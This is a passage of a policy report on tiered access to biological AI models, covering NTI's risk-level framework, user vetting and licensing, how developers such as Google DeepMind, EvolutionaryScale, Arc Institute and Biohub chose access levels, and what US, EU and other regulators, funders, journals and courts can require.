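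The checks build on each other, so a user who needs to meet a stricter condition must also pass the easier checks.

- **Anyone.** The developer makes no checks.
- **Identifiable, legitimate users.** The developer runs an automated check of the user's email address or phone number. It also checks that the user belongs to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in biological AI models. An institutional email address is one way to show this. Others are membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation of the affiliation. If the institution is unfamiliar, the developer can look at its website.
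- **Users with a reason.** The developer confirms the user's identity by phone, video call or government-issued identification. It also looks for signs that the user is part of the scientific community, such as publications, conference appearances or a job at a company that does relevant work. If a training course on preventing misuse exists, the user should have completed it.
- **Users with a specific project.** The developer checks the project plans against documents such as a grant award, looks for institutional support or oversight, and may contact someone else at the institution who knows about the project.

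The third condition is less demanding than its name suggests. Nearly all the suggested checks establish who the user is, and none tests whether the user's stated reason is true. The conditions give developers little help in finding out what someone will do with a model until the fourth, which applies only to the full version of a level 4 model.

Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from the customer screening done by DNA synthesis companies, which make DNA to order. When a customer orders a harmless sequence, good practice is to check the customer's affiliation, much as the framework suggests for level 2. If the sequence resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, companies check the customer more closely, and the framework's checks for levels 3 and 4 are based on this closer screening. For such orders, companies often go further than the framework does even at level 4. They may ask for documents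 proving that the customer's institution is legitimate and for signed approval from its biosafety officer.

The framework's checks are lighter than those for DNA companies because a model supplies only information, while a DNA company supplies physical material. Carter and Butchello recommend extra oversight if a model is connected to laboratory robots. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves out a difference that favors stricter checks on models. A DNA company can check its customer again at every order, while a developer who hands over weights checks the user once, and that check has to cover every design the user will ever make.

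The checks also do little to stop a malicious insider, who would have the right email address, publications and perhaps a suitable grant. Carter and Butchello accept that the decisions ultimately depend on the good-faith judgement of the people who make them.

Many of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed thought that simple registration for level 2 models would reduce risk without much burden on users, who already register for other scientific services. Small laboratories with frequent staff changes could struggle to maintain even this process, so Carter and Butchello favour shared platforms that would vet users for many models at once.

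### Licences and resharing

Vetting achieves little if an approved user can give the weights to anyone else. The framework therefore matches each risk level with licence terms:

| Risk level | May a user share the model? |
|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, under an ordinary open-source licence |
| 2 | Yes, but only with other identifiable, legitimate users |
| 3 and 4 | No |

For level 1, Carter and Butchello suggest something like the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and distribute software as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it.

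The level 2 terms make each user responsible for vetting the next. If the developer gives the weights to a university group, which shares them with a company, the company must vet any contractor it shares them with in turn. The developer may never learn that the contractor has a copy. This arrangement is convenient for scientists who build on each other's models, but the checks are likely to become less careful as the weights move further from the developer.

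At levels 3 and 4, a developer can require users to sign the terms instead of clicking "I agree". Signing makes users more likely to notice the terms, though it can't stop someone who intends to break them. A stronger option is to let users work with the weights inside a protected system that blocks downloads and exports. Carter and Butchello also suggest licence clauses that require users to keep any built-in safeguards, such as screening software or watermarks (hidden marks that identify which model produced a design).

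No standard licences exist for biological AI models, so each developer has to write its own or pay a lawyer to do it. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for templates. A template would need to specify whether a fine-tuned version counts as the same model. If it does, a ban on resharing the model also stops users from publishing their fine-tuned versions.

### One model, three users

The level 3 example is a model that designs versions of adeno-associated virus, a common gene-therapy vector. Many people have been exposed to the natural virus and have antibodies that can block the treatment. A version that evades those antibodies could make gene therapy possible for more patients. But the same property in a virus that causes disease would make outbreaks harder to control.

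Suppose a method developer at a university wants to improve the model by fine-tuning it on measurements from a partner laboratory. If the API doesn't allow fine-tuning, she needs the weights, so she has to be an identifiable, legitimate user with a reason. She has a university email address and several publications, and she confirms her identity on a video call. Her reason should qualify, because Carter and Butchello want developers to accept further development of a model as legitimate whenever possible. Getting access is therefore fairly easy, but sharing the improved model may be harder. The licence forbids her to share the original model and may also cover her version, so other scientists could read her paper but might have to apply to the original developer before they could use her work.

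A hospital laboratory wants a short list of vectors to test for patients whose antibodies rule out the existing treatment. It needs only designs, so hosted access is enough. A staff member registers with a hospital email address, the host confirms the affiliation, and the laboratory can start work without giving a reason. The laboratory might generate thousands of designs in a week while looking for good candidates. Carter and Butchello suggest further verification for users who send unusually many requests, so the host may still contact the laboratory later. If the hospital wanted to run the model on its own computers to keep its designs confidential, it would have to pass the same checks as the method developer.

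The rules are hardest to apply to a researcher with no institution. A retired virologist without an institutional email address could still qualify for the hosted version through membership of a relevant group, perhaps a scientific society. If he wanted the weights, his old publications would help show that he belongs to the scientific community. A self-taught newcomer with no publications or group could only offer a reasonable explanation, and the result would depend heavily on who read it. One host might arrange a call, while another might reject the application because that is quicker and safer for the host.

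Feldman and colleagues propose instead that research institutions vouch for their own researchers, in a system modelled on the rules banks follow to prevent money laundering. This would save the host work and suit the method developer and the hospital, but the retired virologist would have nobody to vouch for him. The flexibility of NTI's checks helps people like him, though it makes decisions less predictable.

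If the developer had put the same model at level 2, all three could have used the hosted version without any checks. That would spare the hospital only a short registration form, but it could determine whether the newcomer gets to use the model at all.

### How the framework treats benefit

The framework accounts for benefit through its principle of equitable access, but it does not measure each model's benefit. Two models with the same risk level get the same access rule even if one is far more valuable.

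Suppose two models are both at level 3. For each, letting anyone download the weights, instead of only vetted users, would add $8 million a year in expected harm. It would also add $3 million a year in benefits from the first model and $50 million from the second. (These figures are invented.) If the developer compared risk and benefit directly, it would restrict the first model and release the second openly, but under the framework it would restrict both.

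Leaving benefit out, like setting a risk ceiling, prevents developers from using optimistic claims about benefit to justify looser access. The framework also limits what legitimate users lose, because they can still get the model at every level. They lose some benefit through delays, mistaken refusals and limits on resharing, but for most models they lose much less than if the model were withheld completely.

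The loss could still be large for a model that many other projects build on, or one that researchers need urgently during an outbreak. The access table has no faster route for emergencies. A developer could correct for this, without putting a figure on the benefit, by spending more on vetting for especially valuable models. The access conditions would stay the same, but legitimate users might wait hours instead of weeks.

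The framework also takes little account of marginal risk. New data can raise a model's level because they may give it unique abilities, but no step lowers the level when an equally capable model is already free to download.

### Where one level ends and the next begins

Each risk level has an example but no threshold. Carter and Butchello write that an aggravating factor "may warrant" a higher level, but they don't specify how far it should raise a model's level or what to do when a model has two such factors. Developers therefore have to judge how closely their model resembles the four examples.

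Evo is hard to assign to a level. It is a general genome model, like the level 2 example, but laboratories have since made working phages from genomes that versions of it designed. An assessor following the guidance could move it to level 3 because it can produce novel designs that work, or leave it at level 2 because phages infect only bacteria and Evo's developers excluded human viruses from its training data.

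Evo's history also shows that a model's risk level can rise after release, because other people's experiments can reveal what it can do. Raising the level then helps only if the developer still controls the weights, and Evo's weights are already public.

Developers choose the level themselves, so their incentives matter too. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, Turner (2026) writes as an academic who sits on promotion and tenure committees. These committees took years to start crediting open-source software, and Turner expects that most won't see a managed release as a comparable achievement. Hosting a model also costs money, so an academic whose model falls between levels 1 and 2 has two reasons to choose level 1, which would make the model permanently open. A second opinion from someone with no stake in the model would help most at this boundary.

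Carter and Butchello anticipate much of this criticism. They call their way of assigning levels a "starting point" and say their guidance is not prescriptive. They expect the basic structure to last, with access rules depending on the risk level and the form of access, while the examples, aggravating factors and checks change as people gain experience. This is a fair defence of a first version, since fixed thresholds would have suggested a precision nobody can yet achieve. But without fixed thresholds, two laboratories could give similar models different levels, and a misuser could go to the less careful one. A journal or regulator would find it hard to say that either laboratory had broken the rules.

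Work on clearer risk tiers has been slow. When NTI announced the framework in January 2026, it promised to develop them and to explore building a platform to demonstrate them. In February, Yassif, a senior adviser to NTI's biosecurity programme, wrote that the next step was "a clearly defined set of risk tiers" and that experts still had to discuss how to define the riskiest models. NTI was still calling the framework "proposed" in September, when Chan and colleagues wrote that developers and policymakers had not established clear, consistently applied boundaries for the most dangerous capabilities.

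Others want more binding or more specific levels. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend that Congress require national standards for classifying biological AI models by risk, similar to laboratory biosafety levels. RAND's *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (December 2026) links particular capabilities to thresholds and policy responses.

Better tests could also make the levels more consistent. In August 2026, NTI and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, described a new group of evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States in *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026). The group plans an exercise in which members use the same test result to make decisions about safeguards and release. If their decisions differ, they will try to find out whether they disagree about the evidence, the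 likely threat or the threshold for acting. The exercise could show how much disagreement over risk levels would remain with better tests. The group accepts that none of the evaluations it studies measures biological risk directly. It also will not assess individual models, so developers will still have to decide which risk level applies to their own.

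## How have developers decided in practice?

Developers made most of the best-known decisions about access before NTI published its framework in January 2026, so they had no shared risk levels to work from. They also had concerns other than biosecurity. Some had a drug business to protect, and others had promised to keep contributors' data private for a time.

| Model or data | Access the developer chose | Apparent reason for the limits |
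|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | A website at first, then weights for non-commercial users | Mainly commercial |
| ESM3 (2024) | Open weights for the smallest version, hosted access to larger ones | Probably both commercial and biosecurity |
| AlphaProteo (2024) | Selected researchers | Probably both |
| Evo 2 (2025) | Open weights, with some viruses left out of the training data | Biosecurity |
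| Microsoft's DNA-screening data (2025) | Approved applicants, through a nonprofit | Biosecurity |
| ESMC and ESMFold2 (2026) | Open weights, plus a website that blocks some requests | Biosecurity, on the website only |
| CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine (in development) | Stricter checks for riskier functions | Biosecurity, privacy and the rights of data owners |

### AlphaFold 3 and the commercial motive

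When Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024, it withheld the code and weights, both of which it had released for AlphaFold 2. Outside scientists could use a website that allowed ten predictions a day for non-commercial work. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, users could choose small molecules only from a fixed list, so they couldn't test a new drug candidate.

The developers of AlphaFold 3 examined its biosecurity risks before releasing it. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024) describes an internal ethics and safety assessment and consultations with more than 50 experts in fields from virology to national security. The developers compared the model with resources that anyone could already use, including a public archive containing structures of viral proteins. They concluded that the model was safe to release and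 did not materially raise the risk compared with other structure predictors.

That judgement about marginal risk supports openness, but it does not explain the limits on the website. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) quotes Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's scientific work, giving a different reason for them. The company wanted scientists to benefit while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". Isomorphic Labs is a related company that uses AlphaFold 3 to design drugs.

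Biosecurity did affect one feature of the website, which blocked a small number of viral protein sequences to test ways of screening requests to more powerful future models. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief also mentioned biosecurity when she explained to Retraction Watch how the journal decides whether to insist on code (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024). Readers of her statement could easily have thought the whole restriction was a safety measure.

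More than 1,000 scientists had signed a protest letter by the end of May. Roland Dunbrack, who co-wrote the letter, had reviewed the paper and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. *Nature* accepted pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms, which Dunbrack and his co-writers expected would take months to turn into working software.

Dunbrack told GEN that a cell biologist interested in one pair of proteins could manage with the website, but that people who develop methods needed far more predictions. At ten predictions a day, checking 10,000 pairs of proteins would take more than two and a half years. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist at Columbia University, added that without the weights, nobody outside the company could study how the model worked and where it failed.

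Soon after launching AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind doubled the daily limit on predictions and promised on social media to release the model to academics within six months. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece published by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, objected that a social media post was not a binding agreement. The company kept its promise and released the code and weights for academic use in November 2024 (Isomorphic Labs, 2024).

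Google offers the *AlphaFold 3* weights free for non-commercial use through a request form. It grants access at its "sole discretion" and aims to reply within two to three business days. Users must get the weights directly from Google, so the company knows who has received them and can refuse an applicant. But the main condition, non-commercial use, has little to do with danger. It excludes a drug company even if its security is excellent, and an academic with bad intentions might still qualify.

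Drug companies had the most to gain from a substitute for AlphaFold 3, and researchers soon built OpenFold3 to reproduce that model. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that drug companies embraced OpenFold3 even before its official release. The copy is not exact, partly because some of the technical settings had not been specified.

### Open weights with some data left out

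ESM3 generates new proteins from a partial description of their sequence, structure or function. The company EvolutionaryScale announced it in June 2024 in three sizes. As Biohub's *ESM3* describes, the largest has 98 billion parameters, but the company released the weights only of a version with 1.4 billion and offered the larger models through an API. (Biohub, a research organisation, now runs the ESM project.)

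For the open version, EvolutionaryScale removed data related to viruses from the training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

EvolutionaryScale argued for openness by listing what other people had done with earlier ESM models. For example, BioNTech and InstaDeep fine-tuned one on the coronavirus's spike protein to detect worrying variants, and it flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. This is a strong example of benefit, but such work suffers when a developer removes viral data as a safeguard, so the safeguard reduced one of the benefits that the company used to justify the release.

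EvolutionaryScale also had commercial interests, since it was developing specialised versions of ESM3 for drug design. Hosting the larger models protected that business and kept their weights away from misusers, and the announcement does not separate the two motives. The open version's original licence suggests a commercial motive, because it banned commercial use, which would not stop an attacker. The company later listed that version under the permissive MIT licence.

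EvolutionaryScale also promised priority for early API access to people whose work had the most potential to advance science or produce useful tools. NTI's access table has no rule for prioritizing users by expected benefit, though a host with limited computing power has to choose among them somehow.

The Arc Institute released the weights of the largest version of its genome model Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters. As a safeguard, it relied on excluding viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data. Epoch AI names Evo 2 as one of the few biology-specific models whose developers reported both a risk assessment and tests for dangerous capabilities before release.

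The Arc Institute did more checking than almost any other developer of biological AI models, but still chose the most permissive access level. Its only safeguard was filtering the training data, and fine-tuning can restore what filtering removes. EvolutionaryScale, by contrast, kept control of its larger models.

Developers of biology-specific models have used safety techniques applied after the main training more often than filtering. Epoch AI's survey included fewer than twenty such models with any safeguard. Of these, 65% (about eleven models) used techniques applied after the main training, 35% (about six) had filtered training data, and 6% (about one) filtered requests or results while the model was running.

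### Open weights beside a guarded website

In May 2026, Biohub (2026) announced new protein tools, including ESMC, a language model trained on protein sequences, and ESMFold2, which predicts structures and can help design proteins that bind to a chosen target.

Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* describes how Biohub decided on access to its model. A safety team assessed each component, compared it with existing open models and tested whether it improved performance on tasks relevant to misuse. An appendix gives the details of those tests. Jassi Pannu, who led the earlier work on dual-use capabilities of concern, is a co-author of the paper. Biohub then released the code and weights under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use.

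Biohub's free website is more restrictive. It blocks keywords and sequences associated with controlled pathogens and toxins, and researchers who need them must apply for extra access. Biohub's *Request for Research Access* says approval may take up to 30 days. A vaccine researcher who depends on the website may therefore wait a month to start work that she could begin at once if she were able to run the model on her own computers.

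This is the reverse of NTI's approach, which applies the lighter check to hosted access. Biohub's choice makes some sense if it believes that the models add little risk when skilled people use them, and mainly wants to keep an easy interface from helping beginners misuse them. But the stricter check then falls on the laboratory biologists and poorly equipped researchers whom hosting is supposed to help.

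NTI's framework would probably have led to tighter limits on access to ESMFold2's weights than Biohub chose. The framework would limit the weights of even a general protein model with no laboratory validation to identifiable, legitimate users, and Biohub had tested ESMFold2's designs in the laboratory against five targets for new medicines. Biohub's comparison with existing open models may explain the difference, because NTI's framework places little importance on what people can already download.

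Biohub reports that ESMFold2 matches or exceeds AlphaFold 3 on a range of tests. Anyone can download ESMFold2 and use it, even commercially, so Google's remaining limits on AlphaFold 3's weights now do little to prevent misuse.

### Selected researchers only

AlphaProteo, which Google DeepMind announced in September 2024, designs proteins that bind to a chosen target. The company made it available only to selected researchers.

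Griffin and colleagues had stressed that AlphaFold predicts structures and cannot design a new protein, and that it therefore needed a different biosecurity approach from design tools. AlphaProteo is a design tool, so the reassurance about AlphaFold 3 does not extend to it. But the company also had a commercial reason to keep AlphaProteo to itself, because proteins that bind to a target can become drugs. Outsiders can't tell how much biosecurity and commercial interest each mattered in the decision. The biosecurity case for withholding AlphaProteo is also weaker because researchers could already download RFdiffusion, which does a similar job.

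Google DeepMind has since used selective access more widely. In *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs say they are giving trusted researchers access to Google DeepMind's latest systems to speed up work on vaccines and other countermeasures. Isomorphic Labs has also set up a unit that will use its own drug design engine to help governments and nonprofits during an outbreak. They would receive possible treatments but not the model itself. This could preserve much of the benefit in an emergency, but Isomorphic Labs would decide whom to help first.

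Google restricts access to AlphaGenome, a model for studying how genomes work, less tightly. Its *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* allows organisations to receive the model's weights, again at Google's discretion.

### A third party as gatekeeper

In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their partners published a study in *Science* that tested how well DNA companies' screening software recognises hazardous proteins redesigned by AI. They had kept the project confidential while the companies and biosecurity organisations improved the software. They then had to decide how much of the data and code to share.

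Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that the team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full transparency so that researchers could reproduce and build on the work, while others wanted restraint. The team sorted the material into tiers by hazard and gave control of access to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit.

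Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. The terms also provide for releasing material once the danger has passed, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS can no longer do the job. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the scheme permanently.

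These arrangements address two common weaknesses of managed access, which are that the money runs out and that nobody revisits the restriction. They also ensure that the people who produced the material don't decide who gets access. However, few academic groups could afford an endowment. This case was also easier than most because the material is mainly useful to people who work on DNA screening, so restricting it hinders other scientists little. A popular protein model could attract thousands of applicants, too many for an expert committee to read every request.

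*Science* accepted the arrangement. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard.

### Planning access before the tool exists

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is planning how to manage access to its Pandemic Preparedness Engine while the system is still at an early stage. The engine is meant to speed up vaccine development by combining data and AI tools for tasks ranging from tracking a pathogen to applying for regulatory approval. AI agents would plan and carry out some of the work.

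Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, describe a system with tiered access, with stricter verification for riskier data and tools. CEPI is working with RAND to identify how someone might misuse the system. It also plans to use the same tiers to protect human genome data, clinical data and companies' confidential designs. Users who need the full system will sign legal agreements to protect that information, and these agreements can include biosecurity terms. CEPI could then avoid running two sets of checks on the same people.

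CEPI wants responsible users anywhere in the world to get what they need, especially during an outbreak, and plans to set clear, objective criteria in advance. At a workshop that CEPI and the World Health Organization held in Nairobi in March 2026, participants wanted local circumstances to count in decisions about which institutions to trust. Doing both will be hard, because fixed criteria allow a quick answer in an emergency, while judging an unfamiliar laboratory by its circumstances takes time and knowledge of the region.

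Technical development has only just begun, so CEPI's plan is not yet evidence of whether any of this works. The plan is also not an independent endorsement of NTI's framework, because Sarah Carter co-wrote both and the philanthropy Sentinel Bio has supported both projects.

### Six less public cases

Companies such as Google and Microsoft have lawyers, computers and some influence over journals. Carter and Butchello interviewed six unnamed organisations that had introduced or considered managed access.

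| Organisation | Access arrangement | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Small international group with a tool for testing DNA screening | Planned tiers that depend on identity, affiliation and purpose | Staff time and legal fees |
| Small foundation that shares datasets for training models | Password access, mostly for people it knows | Licences, hosting fees and legal liability |
| US national laboratory working on biodefence | Some tools public, some for vetted collaborators, some only on site under supervision | No established way to judge risk, and a culture of openness |
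| International vaccine collaboration | Contracts with partners, and vetting for future users | Different rules across countries, including export controls |
| Funder and developer of health-related models | Some smaller models public, hosted access under consideration for riskier ones | Little guidance on assessing or reducing risk |
| US national laboratory with a detailed epidemic model | Briefings on the results for federal agencies | Publishing the work |

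Most of the organisations had to improvise their risk judgements. The biodefence laboratory arranged its own consultation with biosecurity experts because no standard method existed. The health funder also consulted experts and carried out detailed evaluations, but still lacked guidance on which precautions suited which level of risk. The group with the epidemic model had instructions from its government sponsor to restrict access, and thought the decision would have been much harder without them.

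The foundation restricts access mainly to protect the people who supply its data, who want time to publish or apply for patents before anyone else can use the data. It deals with biosecurity separately, by removing sequences that match known pathogens or toxins. No single licence suited all the contributors because they wanted different terms, and finding a solution took a lot of time and legal fees. Several organisations asked for standard licences that they could adapt.

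Organisations of every size had trouble publishing. Several negotiated with publishers over which data or tools to release in full, and the epidemic modellers found very few journals that would accept results from a closed model. Google DeepMind and Microsoft published in leading journals without releasing everything publicly. AlQuraishi told GEN that *Nature* seemed to apply a double standard, because it expects academics to supply their code. Small groups have less to offer in a negotiation, though the six cases don't prove that journals favour large companies.

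Unlike most developers, these organisations had all thought about managed access before the interviews. A typical academic developer would be starting from nothing and would probably face greater difficulties.

### What developers have said about benefits

Griffin and colleagues came closest to publishing a comparison of benefits and risks. They argued that discussions of AI and biosecurity neglect the benefits, and gave examples of research that earlier versions of AlphaFold had supported. For instance, a team at Oxford used AlphaFold to help work out the full structure of a malaria protein and show where transmission-blocking antibodies attach to it. The work could contribute to a vaccine against malaria, which kills about 610,000 people a year.

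The death toll shows why the research matters, but it doesn't measure how much AlphaFold contributed. Griffin and colleagues did not estimate that contribution, which would require judging how much sooner a vaccine might arrive because of the model and how likely a vaccine was to arrive at all.

AlphaFold 3's developers explained why releasing the model was better than withholding it, but they did not compare a limited website with open weights, which was the issue that caused the protest. John Jumper, one of the lead developers, reportedly told journalists that the model's benefits far outweighed its marginal biosecurity risks. If he was right, the company had a good biosecurity case for giving researchers more access than it did.

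The other developers offered even less information about the benefits of access. EvolutionaryScale listed successful uses of its earlier models, and Biohub published tests of capabilities relevant to misuse. In their public explanations, none of the developers estimated how much research would be gained or lost by changing the access level.

Consulting experts did not fill that gap. The fields of expertise that Griffin and colleagues name are DNA synthesis, virology and national security, while many of the protesters worked in structural and computational biology. Security experts can judge whether a model might help an attacker, but to learn how a limit of ten predictions a day would affect research, a developer has to ask the people who planned to run thousands.

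## What can governments, funders and journals require?

Most developers have chosen their own access levels. As of December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union clearly sets an access level for a biological AI model. Governments, funders and journals could limit developers' choice, each acting at a different point and with different information.

| Actor | When it can act | What it has to go on | Must it consider benefits? |
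|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies that fund research | Before and during funded work | The researcher's proposal and self-assessment | Yes, for laboratory work that might be dangerous |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), US | Before or after release, if the developer cooperates | Its own tests and what developers share | No |
| European Commission's AI Office | Before and after a covered model enters the market | The provider's risk assessment and outside tests | No |
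| UK government | At any stage, mainly as an adviser | Its own research and published studies | No |
| Chinese authorities | Before riskier biotechnology work starts | An application or registration | The law sorts projects by risk |
| Members of the Bio Funders Compact | Before and after a grant | The proposal, then the results | Not under the compact, but they judge benefits anyway |
| Journals | After the developer has built the model | The finished paper and sometimes the model | No general duty |
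| Courts | Usually after harm | Evidence from both sides | Depends on the legal standard |

### US research policy

The main US rules on dangerous biological research are conditions on federal funding. A 2024 policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens required oversight of certain laboratory experiments, but only encouraged institutions to oversee computational research that might produce a model able to help design a dangerous pathogen. In April 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) proposed that Congress extend federal oversight to purely computational research and to the private sector.

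In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and told the White House science office to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The order also called for a strategy to govern research that receives no federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

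The replacement policy came in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible pathogen, if it could also seriously harm society. The policy identifies this research by its possible outcomes rather than by a list of pathogens, much as Pannu and colleagues had recommended for judging AI models.

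The policy exempts purely computational research unless it involves an "entity of concern", meaning a country, institution or person that the government considers a threat. The exemption covers building models and using them to design new biological agents, but the policy applies once someone proposes to make a dangerous design in a laboratory.

For computational work, the ban depends on who takes part, not on what the model can do. A university could use federal money to train a model on existing measurements of how mutations affect pandemic viruses, but not to develop WashStable, the imaginary model for detergent enzymes, with a partner laboratory in a country of concern.

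The policy does affect some models through the laboratory work behind them. The level 4 example in Carter and Butchello's framework is a model validated with new experiments on variants of high-risk pathogens. Those experiments might well need federal review, and the researchers would then have to write a plan to reduce the risk, which can include limits on sharing information. Reviewers could use the plan to restrict release of the model, although the policy doesn't mention model weights.

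Researchers first assess their own project and state in writing whether it could be dangerous. If it could, they and a committee at their institution write a risk–benefit analysis, and a single federal review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. That body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not dangerous. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

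A note in the policy calls for weighing a project's possible contribution to medical countermeasures against its potential harm. But if reviewers decide that a project falls within the prohibited category, its benefits cannot exempt it from the ban. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, an official summary from the health department's preparedness agency, describes the ban as covering the highest risks "without commensurate benefits".

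Much of the system is new, and institutions have until January 2027 to form their committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, keeps the earlier pause in place until the agency has its own guidance and the review body exists.

The government has been firmer about turning designs into DNA. In November 2026 the White House announced that anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers that check customers and orders. The Congressional Research Service notes that the duties apply to suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily to the developers of AI models. The policy also doesn't cover buyers without federal funding, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to close that gap. Better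 screening would reduce the harm an open model could do, so it could justify wider access to some models.

### CAISI and Congress

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, is the obvious candidate to test biological AI models for the US government, but so far it has concentrated on general-purpose AI. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* describes CAISI's task as leading evaluations of the most advanced AI systems in partnership with their developers.

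Pannu told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that companies could voluntarily report their safety tests to CAISI but that no federal law required them to (*Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, 2025). Biological AI models had not received the testing that chatbots had. President Trump had already rescinded an order that required reports on some of these models, based on a computing-power threshold.

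Pannu asked Congress to let CAISI define which capabilities of biological models are worrying, and to have it review that list at least every six months. CAISI would also develop tests to use before developers build or release a model, and the results would determine the precautions. If anyone ever builds a model that could design working viruses of many kinds, the precautions might include withholding its code or weights. The proposal would come close to a binding access rule, though it would cover very few models.

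Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June that would establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding. A permanent centre could keep expert staff and develop its methods, but making it permanent would not by itself give it power over developers.

Most current bills on biological AI deal with data and standards:

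- The AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set standards that make biological data easier to use in AI models.
- The Web of Biological Data Act would create a secure portal through which US researchers could find such data.
- The SCALE Biology Act would fund better measurements and technical standards for engineering biology.

OpenAI endorsed all three bills in September, according to CINA Radio's *OpenAI Backs Bills In US Congress On AI, Biological Weapon Threats* (2026). The bills would probably speed up the development of biological models, and none would set rules for who may use the results. Two other bills deal more directly with risk. The U.S. Senate's *S. 3952* (2026) would have NIST develop AI standards and evaluation tools, and it includes measures against the use of AI for biological and other threats. S. 4363 would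 require a federal review of the dangers of engineering biology.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues list dozens of recent bills on biosecurity and AI, none of which is written to set access levels for biological AI models. Current bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

### What courts could do

A court could hold a developer liable for harm that its model helped cause. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe two possible standards. Under one of them, negligence, the developer would be liable if it had not taken reasonable care. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made a written safety plan central to judging whether developers of the largest AI models had taken such care. A similar law for biological models would give developers a reason to document why they chose an access level.

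Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for harm caused by its model no matter how careful it had been, as some courts require of people who keep wild animals. This would discourage open release more than negligence would, even for models whose benefits far outweigh their risks. Under negligence, a court could consider whether the release was reasonable given how useful the model was.

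Either way, the victims would have to show that the model contributed to the harm, which would be very difficult if the attacker had used a private copy and left no record. A university laboratory could not pay for the damage from a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it less than the size of the harm suggests. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat liability as a backstop to safety rules that apply before release.

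### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must assess serious dangers, including biological ones, and reduce them, for example by restricting access. But only general-purpose models can be classed as posing systemic risk, and narrow biological models almost certainly do not count as general-purpose.

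The European Commission's guidelines use two main criteria. The developer must have used more than 10²³ computing operations to train the model, and the model must generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines list models that only play chess or simulate physical systems as examples that fall outside. A model that predicts protein structures looks much more like these than like a chatbot.

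ESM3 is a harder case because it can do many things with proteins. *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) notes that its largest version took about 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the threshold. Hopkins argues that protein sequences could count as a language, since the guidelines don't require the language to be human. The guidelines also make exceptions for models that fail the usual criteria but perform a wide range of tasks.

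Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, want the EU AI Act to cover ESM3 but conclude that it does not appear to at present. The guidelines explain the language criterion by pointing to what models can do with text and speech, which suggests human language. However, the Act's own criteria for systemic risk mention biological sequences, so its drafters evidently considered such models. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle the question.

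Qureshi and colleagues attribute the figure of 10²⁴ operations to the smallest version of ESM3, the one with open weights. This looks like a mistake. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or units of training data. Their figures for the small model give 6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion, or about 6.5 × 10²¹, which is less than a tenth of the threshold. The version anyone can download would therefore probably not meet the computing criterion, even if protein sequences counted as language.

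Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk and revise the guidelines. Lawmakers could also amend the AI Act to cover dangerous models that are not general-purpose, though that would take much longer. Outside the Act, they could add biological models to export controls, which do not currently list them, or include them in the proposed EU Biotech Act. The AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and universities produce most biological AI models, so many would remain outside the Act even if it were amended this way.

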